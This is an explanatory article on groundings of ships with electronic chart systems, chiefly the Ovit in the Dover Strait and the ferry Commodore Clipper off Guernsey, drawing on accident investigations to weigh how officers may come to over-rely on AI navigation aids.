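# ECDIS-assisted groundings as a precedent for reliance on AI navigation aids

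## What does an electronic chart system do, and how should it prevent a grounding?

An Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS) is a computer on a ship's bridge that shows the ship's live position on an official electronic chart and warns of charted dangers. It has replaced the paper chart on most large ships. The officer of the watch (OOW), who is currently in charge of navigation, can see at a glance where the ship is, where it should be under the plan, and how far it is from shallow water.

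Ships with a working ECDIS have run aground on shoals that the chart plainly showed. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), which finds the causes of accidents and does not assign blame, has investigated several of these groundings. Its *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) covers a tanker that ran onto a bank in the Dover Strait. In the foreword, the chief inspector counted three groundings caused partly by officers' failure to use the ECDIS properly.

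Mariners call such an accident an "ECDIS-assisted grounding", which usually means a grounding to which misuse of the ECDIS contributed. It is unclear who coined the phrase, but Mondaq's *A series of digital navigation articles*, written by maritime lawyers, says it "is not new". The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) also used it, in quotation marks, in *Grounding of Bulk Carrier Muros*, a paper it submitted to a working group of the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO). The phrase may be modelled on an older joke. In a gCaptain forum thread, *Tug and Barge Grounding Near Kodiak, Alaska Causes $1.4 Million in Damages*, a mariner compared a term of this kind to the "radar-assisted collision" of radar's early days in the merchant fleet.

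AI navigation aids raise the same worry. They use machine learning or automated optimisation to propose routes, detect vessels or recommend manoeuvres to an officer who still decides. Orca AI, which sells one, describes the technology as combining sensors with machine learning to analyse traffic and detect risks earlier. The ECDIS groundings may show how officers will come to depend on such aids and how that dependence will fail. Some people in shipping already reason this way. Tsimplis, in *Information Technology in Navigation*, names the experience with radar, satellite navigation and ECDIS as a source of scepticism about putting more information technology on the bridge. But the comparison could mislead, because an ECDIS checks a position against a chart using numbers an officer typed in, whereas an AI aid makes recommendations, and there may be no wrong setting behind a bad one. How far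 the precedent applies therefore depends on what an ECDIS does and which parts of its protection rely on the officer.

### From paper to screen

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) phased in a requirement between 2012 and 2018 for ships on international voyages to carry an ECDIS. According to MAIB, the date for each ship depends on its type, size and age.

| Type of ship | Gross tonnage | New ships built from | Existing ships, by first survey on or after |
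|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger ships | 500 and over | 1 July 2012 | 1 July 2014 |
| Tankers | 3,000 and over | 1 July 2012 | 1 July 2015 |
| Other cargo ships | 50,000 and over | 1 July 2013 | 1 July 2016 |
| Other cargo ships | 20,000 to 49,999 | 1 July 2013 | 1 July 2017 |
| Other cargo ships | 10,000 to 19,999 | 1 July 2013 | 1 July 2018 |
| Other cargo ships | 3,000 to 9,999 | 1 July 2014 | no requirement |

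SOLAS accepted an ECDIS in place of paper charts before it required one, so some owners switched early. The Ovit, a tanker of 6,444 gross tonnage built in 2011, had until its first survey after 1 July 2015 to fit an ECDIS, but it was already sailing without paper charts in 2013. The Muros, a cargo ship, was also sailing without them in 2016, although its gross tonnage of 2,998 put it just under the lowest threshold for mandatory ECDIS on ships of its type, according to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017).

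According to IHO's *ENC & ECDIS*, an ECDIS can replace paper charts only if it is type-approved, uses up-to-date official charts, is maintained to current IHO standards and has an independent back-up, which may be a second ECDIS.

Many owners kept paper charts on board during the change to ECDIS, but this worked less well than one might expect. OCIMF's *Recommendations on Usage of ECDIS and Preventing Incidents* (2020), guidance from an association of oil companies, reports early findings from a joint study by British and Danish accident investigators. On ships where paper was officially the main chart, officers were in practice navigating by ECDIS and marking positions on the paper for the record. Because the ECDIS was officially only a secondary aid, they did not always set its safety limits, so they sometimes relied on it without the protection those limits provide.

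### Position, chart and route

An ECDIS combines the ship's position, a chart and a planned route. The position normally comes from a satellite receiver. In its *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022), the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, also requires connections to a compass and a speed log. The route is a series of waypoints joined by straight or curved legs, and the screen shows the ship moving along it.

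The chart is an electronic navigational chart (ENC), which, unlike a scanned paper chart, is a database. Each depth line, wreck and buoy is a separate record with a position and attributes, so the software can calculate whether the ship is about to cross a given depth line. The calculation depends on the accuracy of those records. OCIMF describes reefs that chart-makers had entered as a single point instead of an area. An officer could plan a track over the rest of such a reef, and the ECDIS might not detect the hazard.

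Hydrographic offices divide ENCs into cells, each made for one of six scale bands: overview, general, coastal, approach, harbour and berthing. A digit in the cell's name gives the band, so GB50202M is a British chart in band five, for harbours. Every cell also has a compilation scale, at which the chart-maker assembled the data. OCIMF advises officers to display the chart at that scale or within one step of it. When an officer zooms out, the software hides smaller features to reduce clutter, and some of these may be dangers.

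A chart's scale also changes where features appear. After the Muros grounding, MAIB repeated part of the officer's planning on the same model of ECDIS. The planned track crossed the 10 m depth line near one shoal on a cell compiled at 1:700,000, but lay more than two miles clear of it on a cell compiled at 1:90,000.

The screen also doesn't show everything in the database. The standard display leaves out spot soundings, the individual depth figures on a chart, until the officer switches them on. A smaller set of information, the "display base", includes the coastline and the safety contour, and nobody can remove it from the screen. IMO describes the display base as insufficient for safe navigation.

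### The protections, from planning to the voyage

Preventing a grounding starts with the route plan. A navigating officer, often the second officer, places the waypoints, and the master should approve the route before the ship sails. OCIMF wants both of them to check it by eye as well as with the software. Clicking waypoints into place is quick, perhaps too quick. The mariner in *Tug and Barge Grounding Near Kodiak, Alaska Causes $1.4 Million in Damages* said that drawing a pencil line across a paper chart was slow and tedious, but made an officer much more likely to notice the depths beneath it.

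The route check is meant to make up for that. It searches the planned route for charted dangers and lists them. The officer sets the width of the search with the cross-track distance (XTD), the permitted distance either side of the planned track. If it is too narrow, the list omits dangers that the ship would meet as soon as it moved aside for traffic, and if it is too wide, the list fills with trivia. A long voyage can also produce too many warnings. The check of the Muros's full route, berth to berth, produced more than 3,000. Even with good settings, the check can miss hazards, and OCIMF reports cases in which officers found the missed hazards by looking.

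The most important setting for preventing a grounding is the safety contour, the depth line that divides water shown as safe from water shown as unsafe. The officer chooses its depth, which should allow for the ship's draught, the height of the tide, the under-keel clearance wanted (the depth of water between the ship's bottom and the seabed) and squat (the loss of that clearance when a ship moves fast through shallow water). On a two-colour daytime display, the unsafe side is blue and the safe side is white.

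An ECDIS can draw the safety contour only along depth lines that the ENC contains. If the chosen line is missing, the system uses the next deeper one. In MAIB's example, an officer enters 15 m on a chart with lines every 10 m, and the safety contour appears at 20 m. This rule is cautious, but it gives water between 15 and 20 m deep the same colour as a reef, although the ship could safely cross it. In the approaches to a port, the ship may have no choice but to do so, and the alarm then sounds over water that the officer knows is deep enough. If the officer enters nothing, the contour defaults to 30 m, which makes the problem worse for a ship of modest draught. Entering too small a figure is more directly dangerous, because the ship can then touch bottom in water that the screen shows as safe.

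OCIMF describes two ways to work around the missing 15 m contour. In both, the officer draws the 15 m limit by hand as a line that can trigger an alarm. One method then lowers the contour setting to the next shallower line, 10 m in this example. This reduces needless alarms, but some wrecks and rocks between the 10 m contour and the hand-drawn line may lose their danger symbol. The other method keeps the 20 m contour and accepts the extra alarms. Either way, the ship's protection depends on the hand-drawn line, so OCIMF asks the master to check it separately.

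Safety depth is a separate setting from the safety contour, although the names are easy to confuse. Soundings equal to or shallower than the safety depth appear in bold, and deeper ones in grey. The setting affects only how soundings look, and only if the officer has switched them on. If the officer sets it too low, dangerous soundings stay grey. MAIB compared four other approved models with the one on the Muros and found that some did not accept a safety depth shallower than the safety contour, while one used a single number for both. The Muros's model, the Maris ECDIS900, also had a safety depth alarm based on the depth at the ship's present position, so the warning came rather late to be useful.

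What turns the contour into an advance warning is the guard zone, the area ahead of the ship that the ECDIS searches for dangers. On the Maris system the officer enters an angle and a time. The angle fixes the width of a sector centred on the bow, and the time, multiplied by the ship's speed, fixes its length. MAIB works through an angle of 50 degrees and a time of 5 minutes at 12 knots:

- width: 50 ÷ 2 = 25 degrees either side of the bow
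- length: 12 nautical miles per hour × 5/60 hour = 1 nautical mile

This sector is about 0.85 nautical miles wide at its outer edge. If a shoal lies dead ahead, the alarm should sound about five minutes before the ship reaches the contour. A shorter warning time leaves the officer less room to turn or stop. If the time is much longer, the sector covers the banks on both sides of a narrow channel and the alarm sounds almost constantly.

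The officer could also turn the guard zone off, at least on the Maris. MAIB's simulations showed that this disabled the contour alarm. Even with the zone on, the alarm worked only if the safety depth was equal to or deeper than the safety contour, which few officers would guess. Some other makers' systems kept the zone permanently on. They also had different names for it, such as "look-ahead", "safety frame" and "searchlight", so an officer changing ships might have to learn the function again. The zone covers only charted dangers, not other vessels. Nearly all the users in DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, the published British and Danish study, regarded radar plotting as the main tool for dealing with other vessels.

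While the ship is under way, the XTD also sets how far the ship can stray from the track before an alarm sounds. If an officer sets it too wide, the ship may drift towards a danger without any warning. With an XTD of zero, as on the Ovit, the slightest deviation sets off the alarm, so the alarm carries no information. A ship that keeps to its track never triggers the alarm, even if the track crosses a sandbank.

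An officer who is looking out of the window will notice these warnings only if they make a sound. The installer has to configure the sound correctly, and on some systems the crew or a service engineer can later disable it. Without sound, the officer will notice a warning only by looking at the right part of the screen in time. Even a working alarm may sound only once. On the Maris system, after an officer acknowledged an alarm, the message stayed on the screen but the alarm did not sound again while the same condition lasted.

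The last protection works without the officer having to set it. If the officer zooms in beyond the scale of the chart data, a pattern of lines that mariners call "jail bars" covers the display. IMO also requires a notice when a chart more detailed than the one on display is available for the ship's position. Both warnings are silent, so an officer who has grown used to them can keep using the wrong chart indefinitely.

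### What IMO makes mandatory and what the officer can change

Most of the equipment in these accidents had to meet a standard that IMO adopted in December 2006, which governs systems installed from 2009 to the end of 2025. (A 2022 revision, optional since January 2026, changes some of the alarm rules.) The 2006 standard made five alarms mandatory, which MAIB lists:

- crossing the safety contour
- deviation from the route
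- failure of the positioning system
- approach to a critical point, which the officer marks on the route
- a mismatch between the geodetic datum of the chart and that of the positioning system, meaning that the two use different reference grids for the earth

An alarm in this sense must make a sound, while an "indication" need only be visible. The warnings about chart scale and about a route planned across the safety contour are only indications.

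So the manufacturer must supply the alarms, but the officer chooses nearly all the settings that determine how useful they are. For the contour alarm, the officer sets the depth of the contour and how far ahead the system checks. For the deviation alarm, the officer sets how large a deviation triggers it. Officers also control the chart scale and most of the display layers, but they cannot alter the official chart data or remove the display base.

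MAIB found that one option in a menu about highlighting dangers almost certainly switched off the mandatory contour alarm on the Ovit's system, even though a classification society had certified that model as compliant. The chief inspector wrote that the current generation of systems could meet the regulations and still run "with key safety features disabled or circumvented".

### The watch alarm and the echo sounder

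Two other devices on the bridge can help prevent a grounding, and neither depends on the ECDIS. The bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) guards against an officer falling asleep or collapsing. It sounds an alarm unless someone presses a reset button at fixed intervals, which were three minutes on the Muros. UK guidance, *Use of electronic navigational aids*, lists it as required equipment in its own right. Pressing the button shows only that someone is awake enough to do so. On the Muros, the lookout routinely pressed it while the officer navigating sat in the other chair.

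The echo sounder measures the depth under the hull with a pulse of sound, and the officer can set a depth at which it gives an alarm. A wrong chart scale or a badly chosen safety contour doesn't affect it, so NGA counted it as a second aid to navigation alongside the ECDIS. OCIMF also recommends comparing its reading with the charted depth to check the ship's position. It measures depth only below the ship, so where a bank rises steeply the alarm may come too late to stop. On a gradual slope it can give an officer several minutes' warning if it is switched on, but the Muros's crew had switched theirs off shortly after leaving port.

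## What happened aboard the Ovit?

At 0434 on 18 September 2013 the Ovit ran onto the Varne Bank, a charted shoal in the Dover Strait with lit buoys on its east and west sides. The tanker was carrying 9,500 tonnes of vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Brindisi. It was dark, but visibility was good and few other ships were nearby. The Ovit was about 200 m from its planned track, which crossed the bank.

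Nobody was hurt, and the hull lost only some of its coating. MAIB was therefore able to examine the ECDIS on an intact ship in Dover. It also reconstructed the passage in a bridge simulator, using positions from the ship's voyage data recorder. (Times are in UTC; the ship's clocks were two hours ahead.)

### A route that nobody checked

The third officer, who was on his first contract since qualifying, drew the route on 15 September while the ship was anchored off Rotterdam. Planning was the job of the second officer, the ship's navigator, but the master expected the third officer to replace him soon and so gave the third officer the work early. There was no handover. The second officer had expected to go home, but a crew change at Hamburg had just fallen through. He was still on board and demotivated, and he did not supervise the planning.

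The route had 47 waypoints and was about 2,750 nautical miles long. The third officer checked it by scrolling along it and zooming in on each leg. MAIB thought this method was unlikely to find every danger, but a diligent look would still have found the Varne Bank. The officer did not consult earlier plans, although the Ovit had passed through the Dover Strait three times in the previous three months. On the company's planning checklist, he ticked "no" for routing hazards. The crew left a second checklist, written for ships with ECDIS, blank.

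The route check had detected the danger. The Ovit's ECDIS, a Maris 900, opens the route-check page automatically when an officer activates a new plan. When investigators viewed that page after the accident, it clearly showed at the top that the route was unsafe, and the list of hazards included grounding on the Varne Bank. But the words "no alarms" appeared at the bottom left, referring to the data coming into the system, not to the route. When the investigators showed the page to the ship's officers, the officers took "no alarms" to mean that the route had no hazards. It isn't certain that the third officer made the same mistake on 15 September, because MAIB describes only his check by eye, but anyone on board who glanced at the page would probably have been reassured.

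The master did not look at the route before the ship sailed, and he held no briefing. The Ovit was his first ship with ECDIS as the primary means of navigation. He was not confident using it, so he relied on junior officers who could not use it effectively either. MAIB considered it reasonable to have the third officer plan the route, but "astonishing" that the second officer did not help and the master did not check the plan.

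### The watch

The officer of the watch that morning was the chief officer, who was 27 and on his first contract in that rank. A deck cadet kept the lookout.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0230 | The chief officer took over the watch. The ship was on autopilot at 12 to 13 knots. |
| 0251 | The ship crossed the 30 m depth line, its safety contour. |
| About 0300 | The autopilot heading changed from 206° to 225°. |
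| 0411 | An automatic alarm sounded at Dover Coastguard, and the operator dismissed it. |
| 0417 | The ship passed close to the Varne Light Float and crossed the 30 m line again. |
| 0427 | The ship passed over a charted depth of 13 m. |
| 0432 | The ship began to slow. |
| 0434 | The ship stopped on the bank. |
| 0437 | An engineering alarm sounded. The chief officer set the propulsion to zero and telephoned the master, who stayed in his cabin. |
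| 0443 | The second engineer reported that propulsion was available. The chief officer applied power, but the ship did not move. |
| 0449 | Dover Coastguard radioed that the ship might be on the Varne Bank. The chief officer replied that he had an engine breakdown. |
| 0453 | The chief officer zoomed in on the ECDIS and realised that the ship was aground. |

The chief officer did not review the route ahead when he took over the watch, so he did not know that it crossed a bank. He spent most of the next two hours in a chair facing the ECDIS and the radar. According to the MAIB, he used the ECDIS only to check the ship's position against its track. This check showed no problem before the ship grounded, because it could not detect that the track itself was unsafe.

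After the grounding he interpreted each new sign as engine trouble, including the ship's lack of response to power. The coastguard operator asked how much water was under the keel, and after a pause he answered "approximately 10m", although the ship was resting on the bottom. MAIB thinks the radio call probably prompted him to zoom in at 0453, 19 minutes after the grounding. He told the coastguard that the ship was aground only at 0507, when the operator asked him directly. Nobody sounded the general alarm or mustered the crew. The tide was 1.4 m high and falling when the ship struck. The Ovit floated free between 0716 and 0722, when the tide had risen to about 4.2 m.

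### Warnings that carried no information

The crew had the safety contour at 30 m, the manufacturer's default. The company's own manual gave a formula for it:

(draught + squat) × 1.5 = (7.9 m + 1 m) × 1.5 = 13.35 m

With that figure entered, the ECDIS would have used the chart's 20 m line. On the same page, the shallow contour, which affects only the shading, was set to 9 m and the safety depth to 13 m, both close to the numbers in the formula. Someone may have calculated the right figure but not entered it for the safety contour, though MAIB does not discuss this.

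A 30 m contour was nearly useless to a ship of this draught. In 30 m of water the Ovit had about 22 m under its keel, so it could safely cross the line repeatedly during ordinary coastal trading. It did so at 0251 without incident. An alarm is informative only if it is more likely to go off before trouble than at other times. If nearly all crossings are harmless, an officer who ignores every alarm will usually be right but will also miss the dangerous one. MAIB concluded that crossing the contour had become a routine event, which the officers probably often ignored. The colours on the chart had the same defect, since water 25 m deep was on the same side of the contour as the Varne Bank. In the simulator, a display with a 20 m contour showed much more clearly where the safe water was.

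The timings suggest that a working alarm set to a 20 m contour would have given at least 22 minutes' warning of the grounding. The ship crossed the 30 m line at 0417 and a charted depth of 13 m at 0427, so it must have crossed the 20 m line between those times. The guard zone reached 15 minutes ahead, so the alarm was due by 0412. MAIB did not make this calculation. It also did not count how often the ship would have crossed a 20 m contour harmlessly on the same voyage, so it's hard to know whether the chief officer would have taken any notice.

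The XTD was set to 0.00 nautical miles, and the system's log held many of the needless alarms that this setting produces. A sensible XTD would not have prevented this grounding, because the track was unsafe. But the alarm message stays up after an officer acknowledges it, so the panel must have shown an alarm for much of the voyage, which probably made a second one harder to notice. The zero setting may also have narrowed the route check, though the check still listed the Varne Bank because the track ran over it.

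The chart was also wrong for the area. The chief officer had matched the ECDIS to the 12-mile range of the radar beside it, a natural choice when comparing two screens. This set the display scale to 1:151,712, which MAIB found left safety-critical information off the display. The chart data came from a general cell compiled at 1:350,000, so the display was enlarged to more than twice its proper scale and the "jail bars" covered it. The chief officer must have seen them, but he did not understand what they meant. A coastal cell at 1:45,000 was on board, but automatic loading was off and he did not load the cell himself.

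### Why no contour alarm sounded

None of the ECDIS alarms made a sound. Investigators found that the output port for the audible alarm had no configuration, so no signal reached the speaker. The installer had certified in April 2011 that all configuration was complete, and the system's other settings were correct. MAIB therefore left open whether the sound had never worked or someone had tampered with the port after installation. Either way, the officers had sailed without audible alarms for a considerable time. They knew about the defect but had not reported it, although the company had a well-established procedure for doing so.

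Later MAIB accounts describe the silent alarm less carefully than the original investigation did. The official summary page, MAIB's *Grounding of oil/chemical tanker Ovit* (2014), describes the audible alarm as "disabled". MAIB (2015), in its report on the ferry Commodore Clipper, stated that the alarm "was switched off" and that the ECDIS gave no warning of the grounding. Both wordings suggest that somebody turned the alarm off deliberately, which the original investigation did not establish. It is also not quite true that there was no warning. A photograph of the screen, taken while the ship was aground, shows two active alarms, one for the XTD and the other a "grounding alert", this model's safety depth alarm. In the simulator, the grounding alert came at 0427, seven minutes before the grounding. On the Ovit it was a silent line of text next to an alarm that the officers were used to seeing.

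The photograph does not show the mandatory contour alarm. The alarm should have appeared before the ship crossed the 30 m line at 0417, because the guard zone reached 15 minutes ahead. There are three explanations for its absence, and what was at fault depends on which is correct.

MAIB originally attributed the lack of an alarm to the menu option that controls when dangers are highlighted, which the crew had set to "never". The option should have affected only the highlighting, and an alarm should still have sounded for any danger in the guard zone. MAIB recommended that the manufacturer, Marine Information Systems (Maris), correct this.

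Maris disagreed, maintaining that its system met IMO standards and that inadequate installation had caused the failure, according to MAIB's *Annual Report 2014* (2015). MAIB accepted this and closed the recommendation as "partially accepted". But the known installation fault, the unconfigured sound port, does not explain why the message was missing from the screen when two others were there. Maris may have had another fault in mind, but none appears in the published summary of its response.

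The third explanation comes from simulations after the Muros grounding. MAIB (2017) found that this model's contour alarm failed if the safety depth was shallower than the safety contour, a setting the operator manual told users to avoid. The Ovit's safety depth was 13 m and its safety contour was 30 m, so by this finding the alarm could not have worked whatever the menu option was. Setting the contour to the company's figure of 13.35 m would not have helped unless someone had also raised the safety depth. MAIB did not apply this result to the Ovit, and the two ships may have had different software. But this is the only one of the three explanations based on a published test of the alarm, and it makes the manufacturer's account harder to accept.

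### Warnings from outside the ECDIS

The buoys on either side of the bank are cardinal marks, whose lights flash in patterns that show which side has safe water. In the simulator, their lights came into view at five nautical miles, about 25 minutes away at the Ovit's speed. The Varne Light Float was visible from just over ten nautical miles. The cadet saw flashing white lights ahead through binoculars, but he did not identify them or mention them to the chief officer. MAIB thought a report might not have helped, because the chief officer had not compared the view from the window with his instruments and might not have understood what the lights meant.

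The echo sounder was connected to the ECDIS, but the officers had not set an alarm depth. At 0427 the charted depth of 13 m plus about 1.4 m of tide left roughly 6.5 m under the keel, before allowing for squat. An alarm set at 5 m would therefore have gone off during the last seven minutes before the grounding, which might have left enough time to stop or turn. The watch alarm was also off, but this probably made little difference because the chief officer was awake.

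The last chance was ashore. The UK and French authorities jointly run the Channel Navigation Information Service, which watches shipping in the Dover Strait by radar and radio. Dover Coastguard operates the British side. It had a separate automatic system for the Varne Bank, where two other ships had grounded in 2006 and 2008. The system projected each ship's movement six minutes ahead, and an alarm sounded in the operations room if the projection entered a zone around the bank. The operator was then supposed to find out what the ship intended and to warn it by radio if it was in danger. There were two ways to silence the alarm:

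- "Acknowledge" stopped the sound but left the ship's symbol flashing red, and the alarm sounded again if the ship itself entered the zone.
- "Authorise" cleared the alarm completely. It was for ships that could cross the bank safely.

The alarm for the Ovit sounded at 0411, while the operator was talking to another vessel by radio. The operator chose "authorise" and went back to the conversation. If the operator had chosen "acknowledge", the alarm would have sounded again at about 0417, 17 minutes before the ship grounded.

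The operator at Dover was an unqualified trainee. Both fully qualified members of the watch were on a meal break, and nobody was in charge in their absence. Dover was chronically short of staff. The procedure for the alarm had gone out by email that April but was not in the written instructions, and operators received no specific training in it. MAIB judged that a clear radio warning at 0411 would have had a good chance of preventing the grounding. Dover reached the ship by radio without difficulty afterwards.

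### What the inspectors missed

On 8 September, ten days before the grounding, an inspector examined the Ovit under OCIMF's tanker inspection scheme. The inspection was fairly detailed. In the navigation section, the inspector recorded an out-of-date pilot book and a broken compass repeater, described the passage plan as well prepared, and noted that the officers had their ECDIS certificates. The inspector did not mention the silent alarm or the officers' inability to use ECDIS. A company audit a year earlier had found passage planning "okay" and the officers familiar with ECDIS.

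MAIB saw some value in these inspections. The company audit took place before the officers involved had joined, and the second officer was still doing the planning at the time of the OCIMF inspection. No inspector can check everything. But MAIB thought that many inspectors had no background in navigation, and that those who did might never have trained on ECDIS. An inspector could check paper charts by looking at the pencil lines and corrections, but finding the faults on the Ovit would have meant opening the ECDIS settings page and triggering an alarm.

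### Crew errors and product faults

MAIB's analysis separated the crew's use of the ECDIS from faults in the product. It attributed the contour setting, the XTD, the chart scale and the ignored "jail bars" to the officers. It also discussed the silent alarm under crew use, since although an installer may have caused the problem, the officers had certainly tolerated it.

MAIB found four faults in the product. The "no alarms" wording was misleading, and the contour alarm had failed. The depth settings page did not make the safety contour stand out from several similar-looking boxes. Position logging was also off, and investigators could recover only one position from the day of the accident, at 0412. IMO requires an ECDIS to log the ship's position every minute for at least the previous 12 hours, in a form that nobody can alter. Maris later changed the software so that logging is always active.

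MAIB listed the officers' inability to use the ECDIS among the direct contributors, and the product faults among the issues "not directly contributing to the accident". This is fair for the route, because the third officer drew it over a bank that he could have seen and the master did not check it. It is less convincing for the watch. The officers knew that the alarm made no sound, but probably nothing on the screen showed that the contour alarm had stopped working. Even a more careful chief officer could have relied on it and received no warning.

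The chief inspector, Steve Clinch, gave more weight to the design in his foreword. He called the officers' knowledge of the system "wholly inadequate", despite their training ashore on that model. But he also thought that if a system can be operated badly, some people will do so, because "such is human nature", and that training and company culture could reduce the problem only so far. He noted that more than 30 manufacturers were selling ECDIS, each with its own interface, and hoped that the next generation would be less vulnerable to human failings. Three years later, MAIB acknowledged that its earlier reports had concentrated on whether operators could use the system, and suggested that the design had wider problems.

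### What became of the recommendations

Dover Coastguard quickly added the Varne Bank procedure to its written instructions and training, allowed only watch managers to "authorise" a ship, and required a qualified operator to sit beside any trainee who had not completed the traffic-service course. The Ovit's managers, Ayder Tankers, hired an outside company to audit navigation on their ships and moved their training on specific ECDIS models to computer-based courses. In the foreword, Clinch had described some owners as "resorting to" this method.

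MAIB also wanted better inspections. It asked Malta, where the ship was registered, to propose a campaign of port inspections to test officers' knowledge of ECDIS. It asked OCIMF and the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, to write questions for auditors. Work on both requests was still in progress when MAIB's *Annual Report 2015* appeared.

In the recommendation most relevant to the silent alarm, MAIB asked the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency to propose to IMO that every ECDIS used as a ship's primary means of navigation have an annual performance check, like the one already required for voyage data recorders. The agency refused, arguing that a separate check was redundant because surveyors already covered ECDIS in the annual survey for a ship's safety certificate. The Ovit's annual safety equipment survey took place on 16 July 2013, two months before the grounding,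 and the surveyor found no problems with its navigation equipment.

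## What happened aboard the Commodore Clipper?

At 1515 on 14 July 2014, in daylight and good visibility, the ferry Commodore Clipper struck a charted rocky shoal off Guernsey at 18 knots and kept going. It was on its way from Portsmouth to St Peter Port with 31 passengers and 39 crew. Nobody was hurt, and the ship entered the harbour 12 minutes later and berthed as planned. (Times are local, one hour ahead of UTC.)

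The Commodore Clipper had three officers and a helmsman on the bridge, steering mainly by eye, whereas the Ovit's chief officer had followed a track on a screen without knowing what lay beneath it. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding and flooding* (2015), the Commodore Clipper's bridge team knew their position well. They knew the ship was to the left of its intended line, and the master was already correcting it, but they did not know how far left it could safely go.

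### A familiar channel

The Little Russel is a channel between Guernsey and the island of Herm, with steep granite shoals on both sides. It is four nautical miles shorter than the deeper and wider Big Russel, on the far side of Herm. Ships from the north keep two landmarks in line on a bearing of 220°. This line, called a transit, takes them west of the Roustel, a shoal marked by a beacon.

The master was 60. He had regularly commanded the ship since it entered service in 1999, and had held a licence to pilot ships into St Peter Port since 1991. The chief officer had the same licence. All the deck officers had completed general ECDIS training and training on the ship's own model, a Transas Navi-Sailor 4000. It had been the ship's primary means of navigation for 11 months.

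Planning the voyage took very little time. The master picked "Route 06" from the standard routes stored in the ECDIS, and the officer of the watch updated the tidal data on a board by the chart table. Nobody worked out how much safe water the tide would leave. The ship's managers, Condor Marine Services, had certified the standard routes as safe in all states of tide, so the master had little reason to check. Yet the company's manual advised entering port near high water wherever the charted depth was critical.

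MAIB attributed the thin planning to complacency, which it defined as "repeated exposure to risk without consequence". Part of the evidence was 12 months of data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. The data showed that the ferry had routinely left the approved route further along the channel, passing east of a rock called Grune au Rouge instead of west of it. It had done so without incident each time, presumably often with far more water under it than on 14 July.

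### The last quarter of an hour

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just before 1500 | The master came to the bridge and took over. The ship was about 185 m to starboard of the transit. |
| 1504 | The ECDIS displayed an XTD alarm, without sound. |
| 1509 | The tide reached low water, at 0.8 m. |
| 1510 | The master ordered a heading of 215° to bring the ship onto the transit. |
| 1512:10 | The ship crossed the transit. |
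| 1512:44 | The master ordered 220°. |
| 1513:24 to 1514:25 | The master ordered 222°, then 224°, then 226°. |
| 1515:36 | The ship struck the shoal. The noise and shuddering lasted nine seconds. |

A tidal stream of 2 to 3 knots was pushing the ship to port, towards the Roustel. The master saw this but corrected for it only two degrees at a time. On a heading of 222° the ship was actually travelling at 218°, so it was still moving away from the transit. On 224° it ran parallel to the line. Only on 226° did it start to come back, one minute before the grounding, and its course over the ground was then 222°, just two degrees inside the line. At 18.2 knots, or about 9.4 metres per second, this gained very little:

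9.4 m/s × 60 s × sin 2° ≈ 20 m

The ship was 100 yards (91 m) to port of its intended track when it struck, and there were only about 50 yards (46 m) of safe water on that side of the track. It therefore needed to regain more than twice the distance it did. The master's standing orders included a warning that officers might have to allow 20 degrees for the stream. They also called for parallel indexing, a way of monitoring the distance from land by radar, which nobody used that afternoon.

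As the ship approached the beacon, the chief officer left his chair to judge the position from the centre of the bridge, and the officer of the watch went out to the port side to monitor the beacon's bearing. Both could tell roughly where the ship was, but neither could warn the master that it had run out of safe water, because nobody had worked out where the safe water ended.

MAIB also criticised the lack of an arrival briefing and the bridge layout, which kept the ECDIS out of the chief officer's reach. The screen displayed the course over the ground, so it would have shown him the drift. It would have shown him less about the shoal because of how the crew had set up the system.

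### The depth calculation

The master knew about the shoal. The chart put it 5.2 m below chart datum, the low-water level from which charts measure depth, so the height of the tide has to be added. In his head, the master had compared the depth the ship needed with the depth available:

- needed: 5.0 m draught + 1.0 m under-keel clearance = 6.0 m
- available: 5.2 m charted depth + about 1.0 m of tide = 6.2 m

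The company required at least 1.0 m of clearance. On these figures, the ship would have 0.2 m more than that over the shoal, so the master saw no danger in drifting across it.

He had left out squat, although it was in the formula in the company's manual:

safety depth = draught + squat + minimum clearance − height of tide

= 5.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 6.3 m

The ship should therefore have avoided any charted depth of 6.3 m or less, and the shoal was 1.1 m too shallow. The squat figure comes from a poster in the wheelhouse, which gave 1.18 m for a speed of 12 knots in about 10 m of water. The ferry was travelling at 18 knots, so the actual squat was probably greater. A consultant the company hired afterwards estimated it at 1.46 m.

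The calculation must also include an allowance for error in the chart. Each area of an ENC has a "category of zone of confidence", a grade for the quality of the survey behind it. The data for the Little Russel came from echo soundings made in the 1960s and had a grade of B, which meant allowing for an error of 1.2 m either way in water of this depth. Adding this gives 6.3 + 1.2 = 7.5 m, which MAIB treated as the shallowest charted depth that the ship could cross with an assured clearance of 1 m.

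The allowance turned out to be justified. Guernsey's harbour authority had commissioned a new survey in March 2014, which found the shoal at 4.6 m. The UK Hydrographic Office had received the data two weeks before the grounding and was still processing it. With the surveyed depth, the figures at the moment of impact were:

- depth of water: 4.6 + 0.9 = 5.5 m
- draught including squat: 5.0 + 1.2 = 6.2 m

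The ship was 0.7 m too deep to clear the rock. Squat mattered more than the chart error. If the shoal had been as deep as charted, there would have been 6.1 m of water over it, and the ship would still have touched. Without squat, the ship would have cleared the rock at its actual depth by half a metre.

The master could have reduced squat by slowing down, because squat varies with the square of the ship's speed. At half the speed, the consultant's figure of 1.46 m would fall to about 0.4 m, and the ferry might just have cleared the seabed. Arriving later would have helped much less. The master had brought the arrival forward by about 30 minutes to leave time in port for a planned underwater hull inspection and a lifeboat drill, but the tide would have risen only 10 or 20 cm in that time because it was so close to low water.

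The crew regularly dealt with squat off Portsmouth, which makes it seem odd that such an experienced master forgot it. The seabed there is mud and sand and rises gently, so the ship begins to vibrate and the officers slow down. The rocks in the Little Russel rise too steeply to give this warning. The crew had learned to respond to squat when they felt it, which is different from allowing for it when planning a passage.

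MAIB suggested that a radio reminder from harbour control about the very low tide might have prompted more careful thought. This seems doubtful, as the master already had the height of the tide right to within about 10 cm.

### Settings that could not fit the channel

The crew had set the safety depth to 7 m and the safety contour to 5 m. MAIB considered the safety depth appropriate but not the safety contour, which left the 5.2 m shoal on the side shown as safe. The crew did not routinely adjust either setting for the tide.

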